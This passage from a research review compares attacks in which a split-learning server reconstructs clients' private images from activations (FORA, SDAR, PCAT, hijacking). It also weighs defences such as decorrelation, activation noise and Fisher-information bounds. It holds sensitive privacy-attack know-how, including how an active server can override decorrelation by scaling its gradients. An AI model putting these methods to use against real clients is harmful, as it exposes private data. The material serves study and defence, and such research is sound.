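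The server trains f̃ and D for as long as the client trains. It then trains a decoder on the shadow model's output for the auxiliary images and applies this decoder to the activations it saved from the client's final training round. SDAR, by contrast, trains its decoder and produces images throughout the client's training.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

MK-MMD stands for "multi-kernel maximum mean discrepancy". It measures how different two collections are without pairing up their members. It relies on a kernel k(u, v), a formula that scores how similar two items are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

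k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2s²),

which equals 1 when u and v are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width s determines how far apart they must be before they count as different.

Let u and u′ be activations from the client, and v and v′ activations from the shadow model. The squared discrepancy is

average k(u, u′) + average k(v, v′) − 2 × average k(u, v).

The first two terms measure the average similarity within each collection, and the third measures the average similarity between the two collections. If both collections have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

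For example, suppose the client sends the numbers 0 and 2 for two images, while the shadow model sends 1 both times. Both collections have a mean of 1, so comparing the means would show no difference. With s = 1, and counting each item's similarity to itself, the three averages are about 0.57, 1 and 0.61, and the squared discrepancy is about 0.35. To reduce it, the shadow model has to spread its outputs apart as the client does.

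A very wide kernel treats almost all activations as alike, while a very narrow one treats almost all of them as unrelated, so either gives the shadow model little guidance. MK-MMD therefore uses a weighted average of several kernels of different widths.

The discrepancy is a fixed formula that needs no training, so it may provide steadier guidance than a discriminator early in training. But a discriminator can learn to detect differences that the kernels miss. No experiment in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* uses one without the other, so their separate contributions are unknown. Both compare whole collections of activations, so neither can confirm that f̃ gives a particular image the same activations as f.

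### What FORA recovered

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* tested FORA on two classifiers, a MobileNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained to detect smiles in CelebA photographs. For CIFAR-10, the server's auxiliary images were 5,000 pictures from CINIC-10 that do not appear in CIFAR-10. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes but adds images from ImageNet. For CelebA, the server had 10,000 faces from FFHQ, a collection made for training image generators. The shadow model also had a different architecture from the client's.

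PCAT had an advantage in this comparison because its auxiliary images came from the client's own training set. The table lists PSNR in decibels, SSIM and LPIPS, in that order.

| Collection and cut | PCAT | FORA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, layer 1 | 22.10 / 0.853 / 0.219 | 25.87 / 0.926 / 0.120 |
| CIFAR-10, layer 2 | 17.29 / 0.642 / 0.432 | 22.19 / 0.830 / 0.252 |
| CIFAR-10, layer 3 | 13.18 / 0.291 / 0.615 | 18.93 / 0.622 / 0.381 |
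| CIFAR-10, layer 4 | 11.08 / 0.121 / 0.676 | 10.45 / 0.030 / 0.628 |
| CelebA, layer 1 | 13.45 / 0.333 / 0.634 | 17.72 / 0.485 / 0.320 |
| CelebA, layer 2 | 12.05 / 0.316 / 0.653 | 17.11 / 0.476 / 0.381 |
| CelebA, layer 3 | 11.63 / 0.164 / 0.731 | 14.19 / 0.191 / 0.509 |
| CelebA, layer 4 | 10.60 / 0.092 / 0.738 | 13.00 / 0.192 / 0.621 |

FORA does better than PCAT at every cut except the deepest one on CIFAR-10. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 is at the third layer, where PCAT's images are barely better than a flat colour, at about 12 dB, while FORA's are recognisable. On CelebA the gain is also large at the first two cuts, though with an SSIM below 0.5 the images still lack much of the detail in a face. Part of the difficulty is that the auxiliary faces come from a different collection. When they came from CelebA itself, PSNR at layer 2 rose from 17.1 to 21.6 dB.

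The paper describes FORA's PSNR of 17.11 dB on CelebA at layer 2 as 1.42 times PCAT's. This ratio understates the difference because decibels are logarithmic. The 5 dB gap means PCAT's squared error was roughly three times FORA's.

FORA's shadow model also matched the client's layers more closely than PCAT's did. At layer 2, the cosine similarity between the shadow model's activations and the client's was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on CelebA, compared with 0.59 and 0.48 for PCAT. This is the most direct evidence that comparing activations corrects the mismatch PCAT leaves. An attacker could not measure this similarity, because doing so requires running the same images through both f and f̃.

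At the deepest cut on CIFAR-10, FORA's SSIM falls to 0.030, below PCAT's 0.121. The paper calls this an anomaly, but both attacks fail at this cut. Their PSNR is lower than that of a flat-colour image, so FORA's slightly better LPIPS means little.

FORA may fail at this cut because it leaves out g. Its shadow model outputs 256 maps of 4 by 4, or 4,096 numbers. SDAR has the same number of activations at level 7 and still removes two thirds of the flat-colour error. The classification loss through g gives f̃ some information about which activations belong to which kind of image, while FORA uses only the overall distributions. That information could matter more at deep cuts, where each number summarises a large part of the picture. But the two experiments differ in many other ways. SDAR's activations form an 8 by 8 grid, which preserves more spatial information, and its auxiliary images came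 from the same collection as the private ones. SDAR also had more auxiliary images, although its error rose only to 0.0297 when the server had one for every twenty private images.

*LightSplit* also ran the published FORA code on CIFAR-10, at a cut with 16,384 activations, the number FORA's shadow model outputs at layer 2. The reconstructed images were too bright, with an average pixel value of about 130 out of 255, compared with 115 for the originals. This shift made SSIM and PSNR unreliable and pushed some SSIM scores below zero. The LPIPS was 0.467, much worse than the 0.252 in the FORA paper, though the two papers may have used different classifiers to calculate it. FORA has no discriminator for finished images, so nothing in its training corrects an overall tint or change in brightness.

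A shadow model also lets a passive server use the image generators that work well when the attacker knows the client's weights. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* replaced FORA's decoder with a search through the faces StyleGAN can generate, using f̃ in place of f to check each guess. The sample images from CelebA improved. The paper gives no scores for this version, so it is unclear whether the faces are closer to the originals or only look more realistic.

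### Passive attacks compared with hijacking

Hijacking lets an active server make the client's layers preserve details they would otherwise discard. SDAR and FORA are passive attacks, so they cannot recover those details even with a perfect copy of f.

The difference was small in the available tests. Zhu and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 at level 7 and found that SDAR's error was close to that of hijacking, and its images looked only slightly worse. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports that FORA's reconstructions at layer 2 looked almost the same as those from an uninterrupted hijacking attack, though the hijacking attack captured finer details and sometimes shifted the colours. The first comparison relies on plotted errors and sample images and the second on sample images alone, so they support a claim of similar quality better than an exact ranking.

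Zhu and colleagues also may not have tested hijacking at its strongest. They gave the hijacking server an encoder with the same architecture as the client's layers, which at level 7 means 15 layers. They expect a shared architecture to help the attack, but Pasquini and colleagues had chosen a much shallower encoder because the client could imitate it more easily.

A passive attack may produce slightly worse images, but it is harder to detect. In the same test, the loss on the client's real task fell much more slowly under hijacking than under SDAR, which doesn't alter normal training. Gradient-based detectors therefore find nothing abnormal under SDAR, and the server can keep collecting activations until training ends.

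### Later attacks

SDAR remained the main benchmark for passive attacks on images in 2026, when *LightSplit* described it as the state of the art. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) places SDAR and FORA alongside PCAT and three other passive attacks that learn to invert activations but run at different times. Improved PCAT, like the original, runs while the client is training. MAERA waits until training has converged, when f has nearly stopped changing. FSA attacks split inference, where f is fixed. An attacker who waits faces an f that changes little or not at all, but gives up the earlier versions of g that made PCAT more accurate.

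The survey identifies the same weakness in PCAT-style attacks that D₁ addresses, which it describes as a "feature space gap". Because of this gap, a shadow model can be functionally equivalent to the client but produce reconstructions that lack the original detail. Khan and Michalas describe another attack that uses a generative adversarial network to bring the shadow model's output closer to the client's.

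Others have brought the idea back to active attacks. URVFL (2025) targets vertical federated learning, in which several parties hold different features of the same records, such as different parts of an image. Each party sends its activations to a server. According to Jiang and colleagues, URVFL combines a discriminator with a classifier that uses the labels, and trains each party's network to imitate an encoder that the server has already trained. URVFL's gradients depend on the labels, unlike those in ordinary hijacking, and this is meant to make them indistinguishable from honest gradients.

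## What the attacker needs: data, architecture and a favourable cut

Most results so far come from conditions that suit the attacker, with plenty of auxiliary images and often a shadow model built like the client's layers. A real server may have fewer images, or images of a different kind, and may not know how the client's layers are built. These limits affect some attacks more than others.

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* classifies attacks by whether they need the client's architecture, the client's weights or an auxiliary dataset. The table also shows whether the server must break the protocol, whether its auxiliary images need labels, and whether the attack uses the server's layers g.

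| Attack | Server | Auxiliary images | Labels for them | Client's architecture | Client's weights | Uses g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | passive | none | no | needed | needed | no |
| GLASS | passive | a generator trained on similar images | no | needed | needed | no |
| UnSplit | passive | none | no | needed | no | no |
| Hijacking | active | same kind of image | no | helpful | no | no |
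| PCAT | passive | same task | yes | helpful | no | yes |
| SDAR | passive | same task | yes | helpful | no | yes |
| FORA | passive | same kind of image | no | little effect | no | no |

Since clients can detect hijacking, *LightSplit* treats passive reconstruction as the main practical threat.

An attacker without the client's weights also needs to know the shape of the activations and the size of the client's images. The server sees the activation shape in every message, and in the experiments it is assumed to know the image size.

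### How many images

Zhu and colleagues reduced SDAR's auxiliary data in steps, from as many images as the client had to one-twentieth as many. The table gives mean squared errors with ResNet-20 at split level 7. The last row shows PCAT with the full amount of data.

| Auxiliary images, as a share of the private set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0212 | 0.0220 | 0.0300 | 0.0340 |
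| 50% | 0.0225 | 0.0222 | 0.0310 | 0.0348 |
| 20% | 0.0232 | 0.0226 | 0.0342 | 0.0366 |
| 10% | 0.0248 | 0.0257 | 0.0365 | 0.0393 |
| 5% | 0.0297 | 0.0294 | 0.0409 | 0.0457 |
| PCAT, 100% | 0.0568 | 0.0430 | 0.0484 | 0.0747 |

Five percent is about 1,500 images on CIFAR-10 and only about 325 on STL-10. With 5%, SDAR still removes about half of the flat-colour error on CIFAR-10, and on all four collections it does better than PCAT does with twenty times as much data.

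Zhu and colleagues conclude that the amount of data has a limited effect. This holds less well for PlainNet-20, which resembles ResNet-20 but lacks the skip connections that add a block's input to its output. When Zhu and colleagues cut the auxiliary data to 5% on Tiny ImageNet, SDAR's error on PlainNet-20 rose from 0.0419 to 0.0650, higher than PCAT's error of 0.0610 with the full amount.

FORA also needs few images. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports that, with the cut after the second layer, halving the auxiliary data made almost no difference. With a fifth of the auxiliary data, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for CelebA (2% and 1.2% of the private sets), the reconstructions lost a little quality but kept their outlines and most of their detail.

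When Gao and Zhang varied the number of images per class in PCAT, they measured how accurately the shadow model classified images with g attached, not how well the attack reconstructed images. The client had 5,400 images per class on MNIST, 4,500 on CIFAR-10 and 450 on Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset | Fewest images per class | Accuracy | Most images per class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 90.8% | 25 | 97.9% |
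| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 49.0% | 250 | 89.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 | 45.4% | 25 | 77.1% |

A few images are therefore enough for digits but not for photographs. Gao and Zhang's sample reconstructions also used more data at deeper cuts. For CIFAR-10, the server had 50 images per class with one layer on the client's side and 250 with two. For Tiny ImageNet, it had 5, 10 and 25 as the cut moved from the first layer to the third. The samples therefore understate how much a deeper cut hurts an attacker with a fixed amount of data.

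### How similar the images must be

Pasquini and colleagues tested hijacking with auxiliary images from other collections. They attacked CelebA using UTKFace, which covers a much wider range of ages and ethnicities, and the error was almost the same as with faces from CelebA itself. Attacking UTKFace using CelebA worked about as well, and the server reconstructed infants and black-and-white portraits even though CelebA has neither.

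Pasquini and colleagues also tried less suitable data. In one test, the attacker used STL-10 against Tiny ImageNet. STL-10 has ten classes, so the attacker had never seen about 190 of the 200 private classes. The reconstructions had altered colours and missing details, but the researchers still considered them good enough to threaten privacy. In a medical test, the server used 900 photographs of skin lesions to attack a more varied collection of 10,015. They published sample pictures for both tests but no error figures.

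FORA depended more on matching data for face images. The table compares auxiliary images from a different collection with images from the private collection's own test set.

| Private images | Auxiliary images | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.830 | 22.2 dB | 0.252 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test set | 0.832 | 22.8 dB | 0.207 |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 0.476 | 17.1 dB | 0.381 |
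| CelebA | CelebA test set | 0.777 | 21.6 dB | 0.264 |

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* suggests that face collections differ in how they select and align their pictures, and that object collections are varied enough for such differences to matter less. Alignment could also help explain why hijacking worked so well with UTKFace. Pasquini and colleagues cropped and centred both face collections with the same tool, whereas *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* mentions only resizing for its FORA experiments. If the eyes always appear in the same place, a decoder trained on one collection has less to adjust to in the other. An attacker could crop its own images to match the client's, but would first have to know or guess how the client's were framed. Hijacking also controls what the client's layers learn, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of alignment.

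### Missing classes

An attacker's images may be of the right kind but leave out some of the client's classes. Pasquini and colleagues removed one digit at a time from the server's MNIST images and ran the hijacking attack for 15,000 steps. The reconstruction error on the missing digit was usually only slightly higher than on the others. It was higher still for zero, perhaps because its shape is hard to build from parts of other digits. Even so, the sample reconstructions of zeros were accurate.

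FORA worked despite larger gaps. Its SSIM on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.830 to 0.768 with only vehicles as auxiliary images, and to 0.732 with only animals. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* attributes the difference to the greater variety among vehicles, which may help the shadow model generalise.

PCAT can classify images from a class the server does not have. When Gao and Zhang removed every 3 from the server's data, the shadow model and g together still recognised 95% of threes. When they removed deer from the server's CIFAR-10 data, the pair recognised 70% of deer, compared with 95% for the real model. This works because g had already learned to recognise threes and deer from the client. The shadow model only has to represent strokes, fur and legs in a form that g can use, and it can learn to do that from other classes. The attack also reconstructed images from the missing classes, as shown in sample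 pictures for a client with one layer.

Zhu and colleagues removed classes from SDAR's auxiliary data on CIFAR-100. With ResNet-20 at level 7, the error was 0.0220 with all 100 classes, 0.0241 with one missing, 0.0231 with five missing and 0.0329 with ten missing. Removing ten classes thus raised the error by about 50%, though they describe the effect as limited.

The error probably rose on the other 90 classes too, not only on the ten missing ones. If it had stayed at 0.0220 on those 90, the missing classes would need an average error of about 0.13 to produce the overall figure. That is almost twice UnSplit's error of 0.072 on the same task, where UnSplit recovers almost nothing. The results also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0070 compared with 0.0014, so a few bad runs may account for part of the increase.

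Extra classes in the attacker's data are a separate problem for SDAR and PCAT. Both train the shadow model to make g predict the right label, and g has no output for a class the client does not use. Zhu and colleagues therefore could not use CIFAR-100 to attack CIFAR-10. An attacker could discard the unsuitable images, but enough suitable ones would have to remain. FORA and hijacking do not have this restriction.

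### Whether PCAT needs private images

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* objects that PCAT requires part of the client's private dataset, which would defeat the purpose of split learning. Gao and Zhang say they need only a small labelled dataset for the same task, which they suggest the server collect from public sources. But in most of their experiments, including most of the sample reconstructions, the server's images came from the private training set.

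They also tested PCAT on CIFAR-10 with four sets of attacker data: images from the private set, CIFAR-10 images outside it, an equal mix of outside CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet images, and ImageNet images alone. The shadow model's accuracy fell as the attacker's images became less similar to the client's, but the attack did not depend on having private images.

The undefended runs that begin their tests of defences give more precise figures. With ten images per digit from outside the private set, the shadow model reached 98.0% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.0% for the real model. With 20 images per class on CIFAR-10 and one layer on the client's side, it reached 82.8%, compared with 93.2%. So PCAT does not need private images to steal the client's function.

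The best evidence on reconstruction comes from Zhu and colleagues, who gave their version of PCAT no private images. On CIFAR-10 it removed more than half of the flat-colour error at level 4, but very little at level 7. PCAT can therefore reconstruct images at a moderate cut without private samples, although the server in this test had as many auxiliary images as the client had private ones. The objection is a fair criticism of how Gao and Zhang tested image reconstruction, but wrong about what PCAT requires.

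### The shadow model's architecture

Gao and Zhang tried several designs for PCAT's shadow model. The table gives the accuracy of each when attached to g, with 5 images per class on MNIST and 250 on CIFAR-10.

| Shadow model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler than the client's layers | 73.6% | 87.5% |
| Same architecture | 97.2% | 88.9% |
| More complex | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Built from residual blocks | not tested | 85.0% |
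| For comparison: the real model | 99.1% | 93.2% |

A shadow model that is too simple can fail badly, as the MNIST result shows, while extra layers do little harm. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture should therefore choose a larger network. Using a different type of network can still weaken the attack. On CIFAR-10, the residual version did worse than the simpler one, and its activations had almost four times the squared error of those from the matching design.

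SDAR lost some accuracy when its shadow model had a different design. The table gives mean squared errors with ResNet-20.

| Dataset | Level 4, same | Level 4, different | Level 7, same | Level 7, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0084 | 0.0103 | 0.0212 | 0.0258 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0096 | 0.0101 | 0.0220 | 0.0232 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.0174 | 0.0177 | 0.0300 | 0.0307 |
| STL-10 | 0.0234 | 0.0260 | 0.0340 | 0.0370 |

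The largest increase is a little over a fifth, on CIFAR-10. But this is only a mild test of an attack without knowledge of the client's architecture, because Zhu and colleagues made the "different" shadow model by removing the skip connections from the client's design. The shadow model kept the same sequence of convolutional layers, which an attacker with no information about the client would be unlikely to guess.

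The FORA experiments give stronger evidence. The clients were a MobileNet and a ResNet-18, and the shadow models used VGG, ResNet or DenseNet blocks. The SSIM and LPIPS scores were similar for all three block types. Only the ResNet blocks resembled either client, so keeping the architecture secret seems to protect the client very little against FORA. However, these tests used only the second-layer cut, and *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* leaves larger models, such as vision transformers, to future work.

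Earlier shadow-model attacks depended more on knowing the client's architecture. Without it, the query-free attack of He and colleagues failed even at the first layer, perhaps because it trained its shadow model without using the client's activations or the changing versions of g.

Hijacking works with an encoder unlike the client's layers, but Pasquini and colleagues noticed that a similar one made the attack significantly faster.

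### Depth, width and the numbers that cross the cut

Passive attacks usually reconstruct images less accurately as the client runs more layers. This may be because the server receives fewer activations, or because each layer discards some detail. ResNet-20 helps to separate these two explanations because several of its split levels send the same number of activations. The table gives SDAR's errors on CIFAR-10.

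| Split level | Activations per image | ResNet-20 | PlainNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 | 0.0084 | 0.0144 |
| 5 | 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 | 0.0118 | 0.0217 |
| 6 | 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 | 0.0140 | 0.0260 |
| 7 | 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 | 0.0212 | 0.0350 |

Between levels 4 and 6, the error with ResNet-20 rises by two thirds although the number of activations stays the same. Extra layers therefore make reconstruction harder even when they don't shrink the output. The error rises by another half at level 7, where the number of activations halves. The server still receives a third more numbers than the 3,072 in the image. But the network replaces every negative activation with zero, so many of those numbers may be zero, and their count may overstate how much information they carry.

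PlainNet-20 sends the same number of activations as ResNet-20 at each level, but its reconstruction errors are 65% to 86% higher. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to ResNet-20's skip connections, which help information pass through the network. These connections therefore seem to help the attacker too.

FORA's results also show that more activations do not always lead to better reconstructions. Judging by the shapes of its shadow models, the CIFAR-10 client sends 8,192 activations when the model is cut after the first layer and 16,384 when it is cut after the second, yet the PSNR falls from 25.9 to 22.2 dB.

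Extra layers do not always help the client, however. Gao and Zhang added two blocks to the client's part of a MobileNet on Tiny ImageNet without changing the size of its output. PCAT's reconstruction error fell from 0.0362 to 0.0339, a slight improvement for the attacker. When they instead widened the inner layers, the error rose to 0.0398. Both differences are small, which suggests that a more complex client gives little protection. They do not establish that either change has a consistent effect.

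Widening the whole network, including the output at the cut, helps the attacker. Zhu and colleagues halved and doubled the number of filters in every layer, which changes the number of activations at level 7 from 4,096 to 2,048 or 8,192 for 32-by-32 images. SDAR's reconstructions improved with width on all four datasets, though less clearly for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where the standard network may already carry enough detail. This contradicts the common belief that wider networks resist attacks better because they are more complex.

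Width probably also explains some of the difference between PCAT's original results and its failure in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Gao and Zhang's original CIFAR-10 experiments used VGG16, a wide network that sends 16,384 activations at their first cut and 8,192 at their second. These are 5.3 and 2.7 times the number of values in the image, compared with 1.3 times for ResNet-20 at level 7.

Hijacking worked about equally well at every cut, although Pasquini and colleagues' network produces 16,384 activations for a 32-by-32 image at the shallowest cut and only 4,096 at the deepest. Moving the cut therefore defends a client mainly against passive servers.

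### Several clients with different data

Adding clients does not by itself stop these attacks. Gao and Zhang note that PCAT needs no changes when clients take turns, because there is still only one f, which changes as training proceeds.

SDAR's error rises when clients hold different data. In a Tiny ImageNet test where no two clients shared a class, most of the increase came with the second client, and the error with five clients (0.0395) was only slightly higher than with two. This suggests that having conflicting datasets at all matters more than how many there are. Even with ten clients, SDAR's error was lower than PCAT's with one (0.0484).

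### An attacker who knows neither the data nor the architecture

All the split learning attacks that Zhu and colleagues compare assume some knowledge of the client's model or data. Nobody has shown that a server can reconstruct images without such knowledge.

Such a server would face a worse version of UnSplit's problem, because even more combinations of client model and image would fit the same activations. Auxiliary images rule out most of these combinations by showing what a plausible x looks like, and a known architecture does so by limiting what f can be.

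A server that knows this little may be rare, since the two parties normally discuss the task before training. But a client in the U-shaped form could keep its labels to itself and describe its task only vaguely. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* also lists as unsolved the case of an attacker who does not know the type of data. Zhu and colleagues expect such an attack to be very difficult, if not impossible, but no one has proved that it cannot work.

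## Defences, and which of them a shadow model can copy

If a defence only changes how the client trains, a server that knows about it can train its shadow model the same way. The shadow model then produces the same kind of protected activations, and the decoder learns to reconstruct images from them. Copying the defence stops helping when the client discards information before sending its activations, or adds random numbers that the server cannot reproduce. Both usually reduce accuracy. Checking for false gradients is a separate defence that works only against an active server.

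### Dropout and decorrelation

Dropout sets a random share of a layer's values to zero at each training step, which makes it harder for a network to memorise individual images. Zhu and colleagues tested it against SDAR on CIFAR-100, with ResNet-20 at split level 7, and gave the shadow model the same dropout as the client. At a dropout rate of 0.4, SDAR's error rose only from 0.0220 to 0.0237, while training accuracy fell from 96.3% to 86.1%. At 0.8, the error was still only 0.0250, but accuracy had fallen to 40.2%. Penalties on large weights had no clear effect on SDAR's error at any strength.

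Decorrelation targets the activations directly. NoPeek, a defence whose developers include Gupta and Raskar, penalises the distance correlation between the images and their activations. To compute it for a batch, the client lists the distances between every pair of images and between every pair of activations. It then centres each table by subtracting the row and column averages and adding back the overall average. If the centred tables are A and B, the distance correlation is the square root of

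ΣAᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(ΣAᵢⱼ² ΣBᵢⱼ²).

It is 1 if the two sets of distances are proportional, so that similar images always have similar activations, and close to 0 in a large batch if the images and activations are unrelated. The client and server train the model to minimise

(1 − α)ℓ(g(f(x)), y) + α dCor(f(x), x),

where α sets the strength of the defence. A low distance correlation does not by itself make images unrecoverable. The client's layers could scatter similar images far apart and still give each one its own activations, and a decoder with enough examples could learn that arrangement.

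Zhu and colleagues added the same penalty to the shadow model's loss. The last column of the table compares SDAR's error with UnSplit's undefended error on the same task, 0.0720, which is a rough stand-in for the error of a flat-colour image.

| α | SDAR's error | Training accuracy | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0220 | 96.3% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 0.0257 | 96.3% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.0314 | 94.8% | 56% |
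| 0.4 | 0.0414 | 94.3% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 0.0433 | 74.6% | 40% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that decorrelation is not a viable defence, because the reconstructions are still visibly effective at α = 0.8 and the accuracy loss is too large. Both parts of this argument are open to question. SDAR's error at α = 0.8 was 0.0433, almost identical to PCAT's undefended error of 0.0430 on the same dataset at the same cut. Yet Zhu and colleagues say PCAT struggles to produce reasonable images on CIFAR-10 at levels 6 and 7, where its errors were 0.0382 and 0.0568. A reconstruction with an error of 0.0433 probably keeps broad shapes and colours but loses much of the detail, so it is partial at best.

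The accuracy argument applies only to the strongest setting. At α = 0.4, the client gets nearly all of the protection and loses two percentage points of accuracy. That is the drop in training accuracy, and the drop on new images could be larger.

It is also unclear how much copying the defence helped. Zhu and colleagues credit it for SDAR's resistance to dropout and weight penalties, but they report no run in which the shadow model omitted the defence. Even without the copying, SDAR's discriminator would push the shadow model towards the client's protected activations.

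FORA provides some evidence that an attacker need not know the defence. Its shadow model has no decorrelation penalty and is trained only to match whatever the client sends. In the tests in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, on CIFAR-10 with the cut after the second layer, decorrelation at α = 0.8 lowered FORA's SSIM from 0.830 to 0.563 and its PSNR from 22.2 to 15.4 dB, an almost fivefold rise in squared error. Colours degraded most, while the structure of the images remained. Test accuracy fell only from 71.3% to 69.7%. Decorrelation therefore substantially weakens both attacks but stops neither.

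### Why an active server can override decorrelation

Decorrelation depends on training the client's layers with two gradients at once. The server supplies the gradient of the classification loss, and the client adds the gradient of the distance correlation. An active server controls the first gradient and can make it arbitrarily large.

If the two gradients are equally long and α is 0.8, the hijacking gradient has a weight of 0.2 in the update and the penalty's gradient has a weight of 0.8. If the server multiplies the hijacking gradient by 400, its weight rises to 80, and the penalty has almost no effect on the client's layers. They then learn to imitate the attacker's encoder, which preserves the details that decorrelation was meant to remove. The client could limit the length of the gradients it accepts, but the server would still choose their direction.

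### Noise on gradients

Differential privacy limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one input. In its simplest form, it requires that replacing one input with another change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The guarantee covers only that algorithm's output.

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* tested FORA against a client that added noise to its gradients. At ε = 10, test accuracy fell from 71.3% without a defence to 61.9%, and FORA still reached an SSIM of 0.621. This is unsurprising, because noisy gradients limit what the trained weights reveal about each image but not what the activations reveal. For example, if a client never trained and kept its random starting weights, those weights would contain nothing about the private images, but the activations f(x) could still determine x almost completely.

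The test therefore does not show that differential privacy would fail if the client applied it to the activations.

### Noise on activations

A client can also add random noise to the activations before sending them. The attacker can copy the strength of this noise when training its decoder, but not the particular random numbers the client drew. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* tested this on CIFAR-10 with the same second-layer cut.

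| Noise scale | Test accuracy | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 71.3% | 0.830 | 22.2 dB | 0.252 |
| 1 | 74.4% | 0.640 | 17.3 dB | 0.367 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 0.583 | 16.3 dB | 0.444 |
| 5 | 70.6% | 0.394 | 14.4 dB | 0.550 |

At the highest noise level, FORA removes about 40% of the flat-colour error, down from about 90%, and the client loses less than one point of accuracy. The paper describes the effect of all its tested defences as limited, which understates this result. But the undefended classifier was weak for CIFAR-10, and a little noise improved it, so a better classifier might lose more accuracy. Gao and Zhang also found that noise spoiled PCAT's images, although it did not stop the server from stealing the client's function.

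Noise protects an image less with each pass through the client's data, because the client sends that image's activations again with fresh noise. If f has almost stopped changing and the server can match activations from the same image, averaging 100 copies reduces the noise to a tenth of its original size.

Zhu and colleagues argue, without testing the claim, that differential privacy is unsuitable for activations even without this problem. A strict guarantee would require f to give similar outputs for any two images, including a ship and a cat, so the server could no longer classify them.

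*Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless applies differential privacy to activations. In its system, CliCooper, one client owns the data and several others train the later layers. The data owner scales down each image's activations so that their absolute values add up to at most S, then adds Laplace noise of scale 2S/ε to each activation. It does this once, with a pre-trained encoder, and reuses the stored result throughout training. This prevents an attacker from averaging out the noise, but the data owner's layers can no longer learn from the private data.

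A rough calculation supports Zhu and colleagues' objection when ε is small. If 4,096 activations are about equally large, each is at most S/4,096. At ε = 1, the average noise on each is 2S, about 8,000 times as large. Combining all 4,096 can improve the ratio by a factor of about 64, but the noise is still more than a hundred times stronger than the signal. An ε in the hundreds or thousands would keep the activations useful but guarantee almost no privacy, because the factor e^ε would be so large.

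Deng and colleagues report that CliCooper preserves accuracy and reduces the similarity of reconstructed images from 0.50 to 0.03. The preserved accuracy suggests either a large ε or activations dominated by a few large values. The drop in similarity is therefore better read as evidence of protection against one attack than as a consequence of the formal guarantee.

CliCooper assumes an attacker that knows the client's architecture but has no data of its own, as UnSplit does. UnSplit is a weak test of any defence because it recovers little from colour photographs even when the client is undefended. Noise is also especially harmful to UnSplit, which must match each set of activations exactly while guessing the client's weights. A server with auxiliary images could train a decoder on noisy examples, and CliCooper's result does not show how well the defence would hold up against that.

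### Bounds on reconstruction error

A test can show only that particular attacks failed. Two groups have tried to calculate a minimum error that would hold for a class of attackers, including those who already know the client's weights and so don't need a shadow model.

Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, consider split inference with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the activations. Let J be the table of how much each activation changes when each pixel changes slightly. The Fisher information matrix is

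I(x) = JᵀJ / σ².

The diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix are large when a small change in a pixel value changes the activations a lot relative to the noise. The average of those entries over all d pixel values is the diagonal Fisher information leakage, or dFIL. For an unbiased attacker, the mean squared error per pixel value is at least 1/dFIL.

For a single pixel x with f(x) = 3x and σ = 0.5, dFIL is 9/0.25 = 36 and the bound is 1/36, or about 0.028. The natural attack divides the noisy activation by 3, which also divides the noise by 3, so its mean squared error is 0.25/9 = 1/36, equal to the bound.

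"Unbiased" means that the attacker's guesses, averaged over the noise, equal the true image. Practical attacks are almost always biased, because they favour smooth or realistic pictures. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the bound is 1, an attacker can beat the bound by guessing mid-grey for every pixel, which never gives an error above 0.25. Maeng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not hold for biased attackers, but argue that dFIL is still a useful guide. In their CIFAR-10 tests, a search that favoured smooth images recovered nothing at any of three cuts once 1/dFIL reached 10.

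They also developed ReFIL, a training method that reaches a chosen dFIL with less noise. It compresses the activations before the cut and trains the client's layers to be less sensitive to small changes in the image. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 that scored 93.1% without protection.

| Cut | 1/dFIL = 1 | 1/dFIL = 10 | 1/dFIL = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 24.3% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
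| After block 4 | 92.0% | 86.9% | 47.7% |
| After block 6 | 90.8% | 90.2% | 84.5% |

The model can therefore tolerate the noise at a deep cut but not at a shallow one. Maeng and colleagues leave split learning to future work. The bound would weaken there because Fisher information from independent observations adds up. If f stayed the same, ten passes of the same input with fresh noise would divide the minimum error by ten.

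Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, drop the requirement that the attacker be unbiased. Their attacker knows the client's layers and the full distribution of possible images. The best it can do is to answer with the average of all the images that could have produced z, weighted by their probability. Its mean squared error is at least

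(1/2πe) exp(2H(x|z)/d),

where H(x|z) is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the image remains once the attacker has seen the activations.

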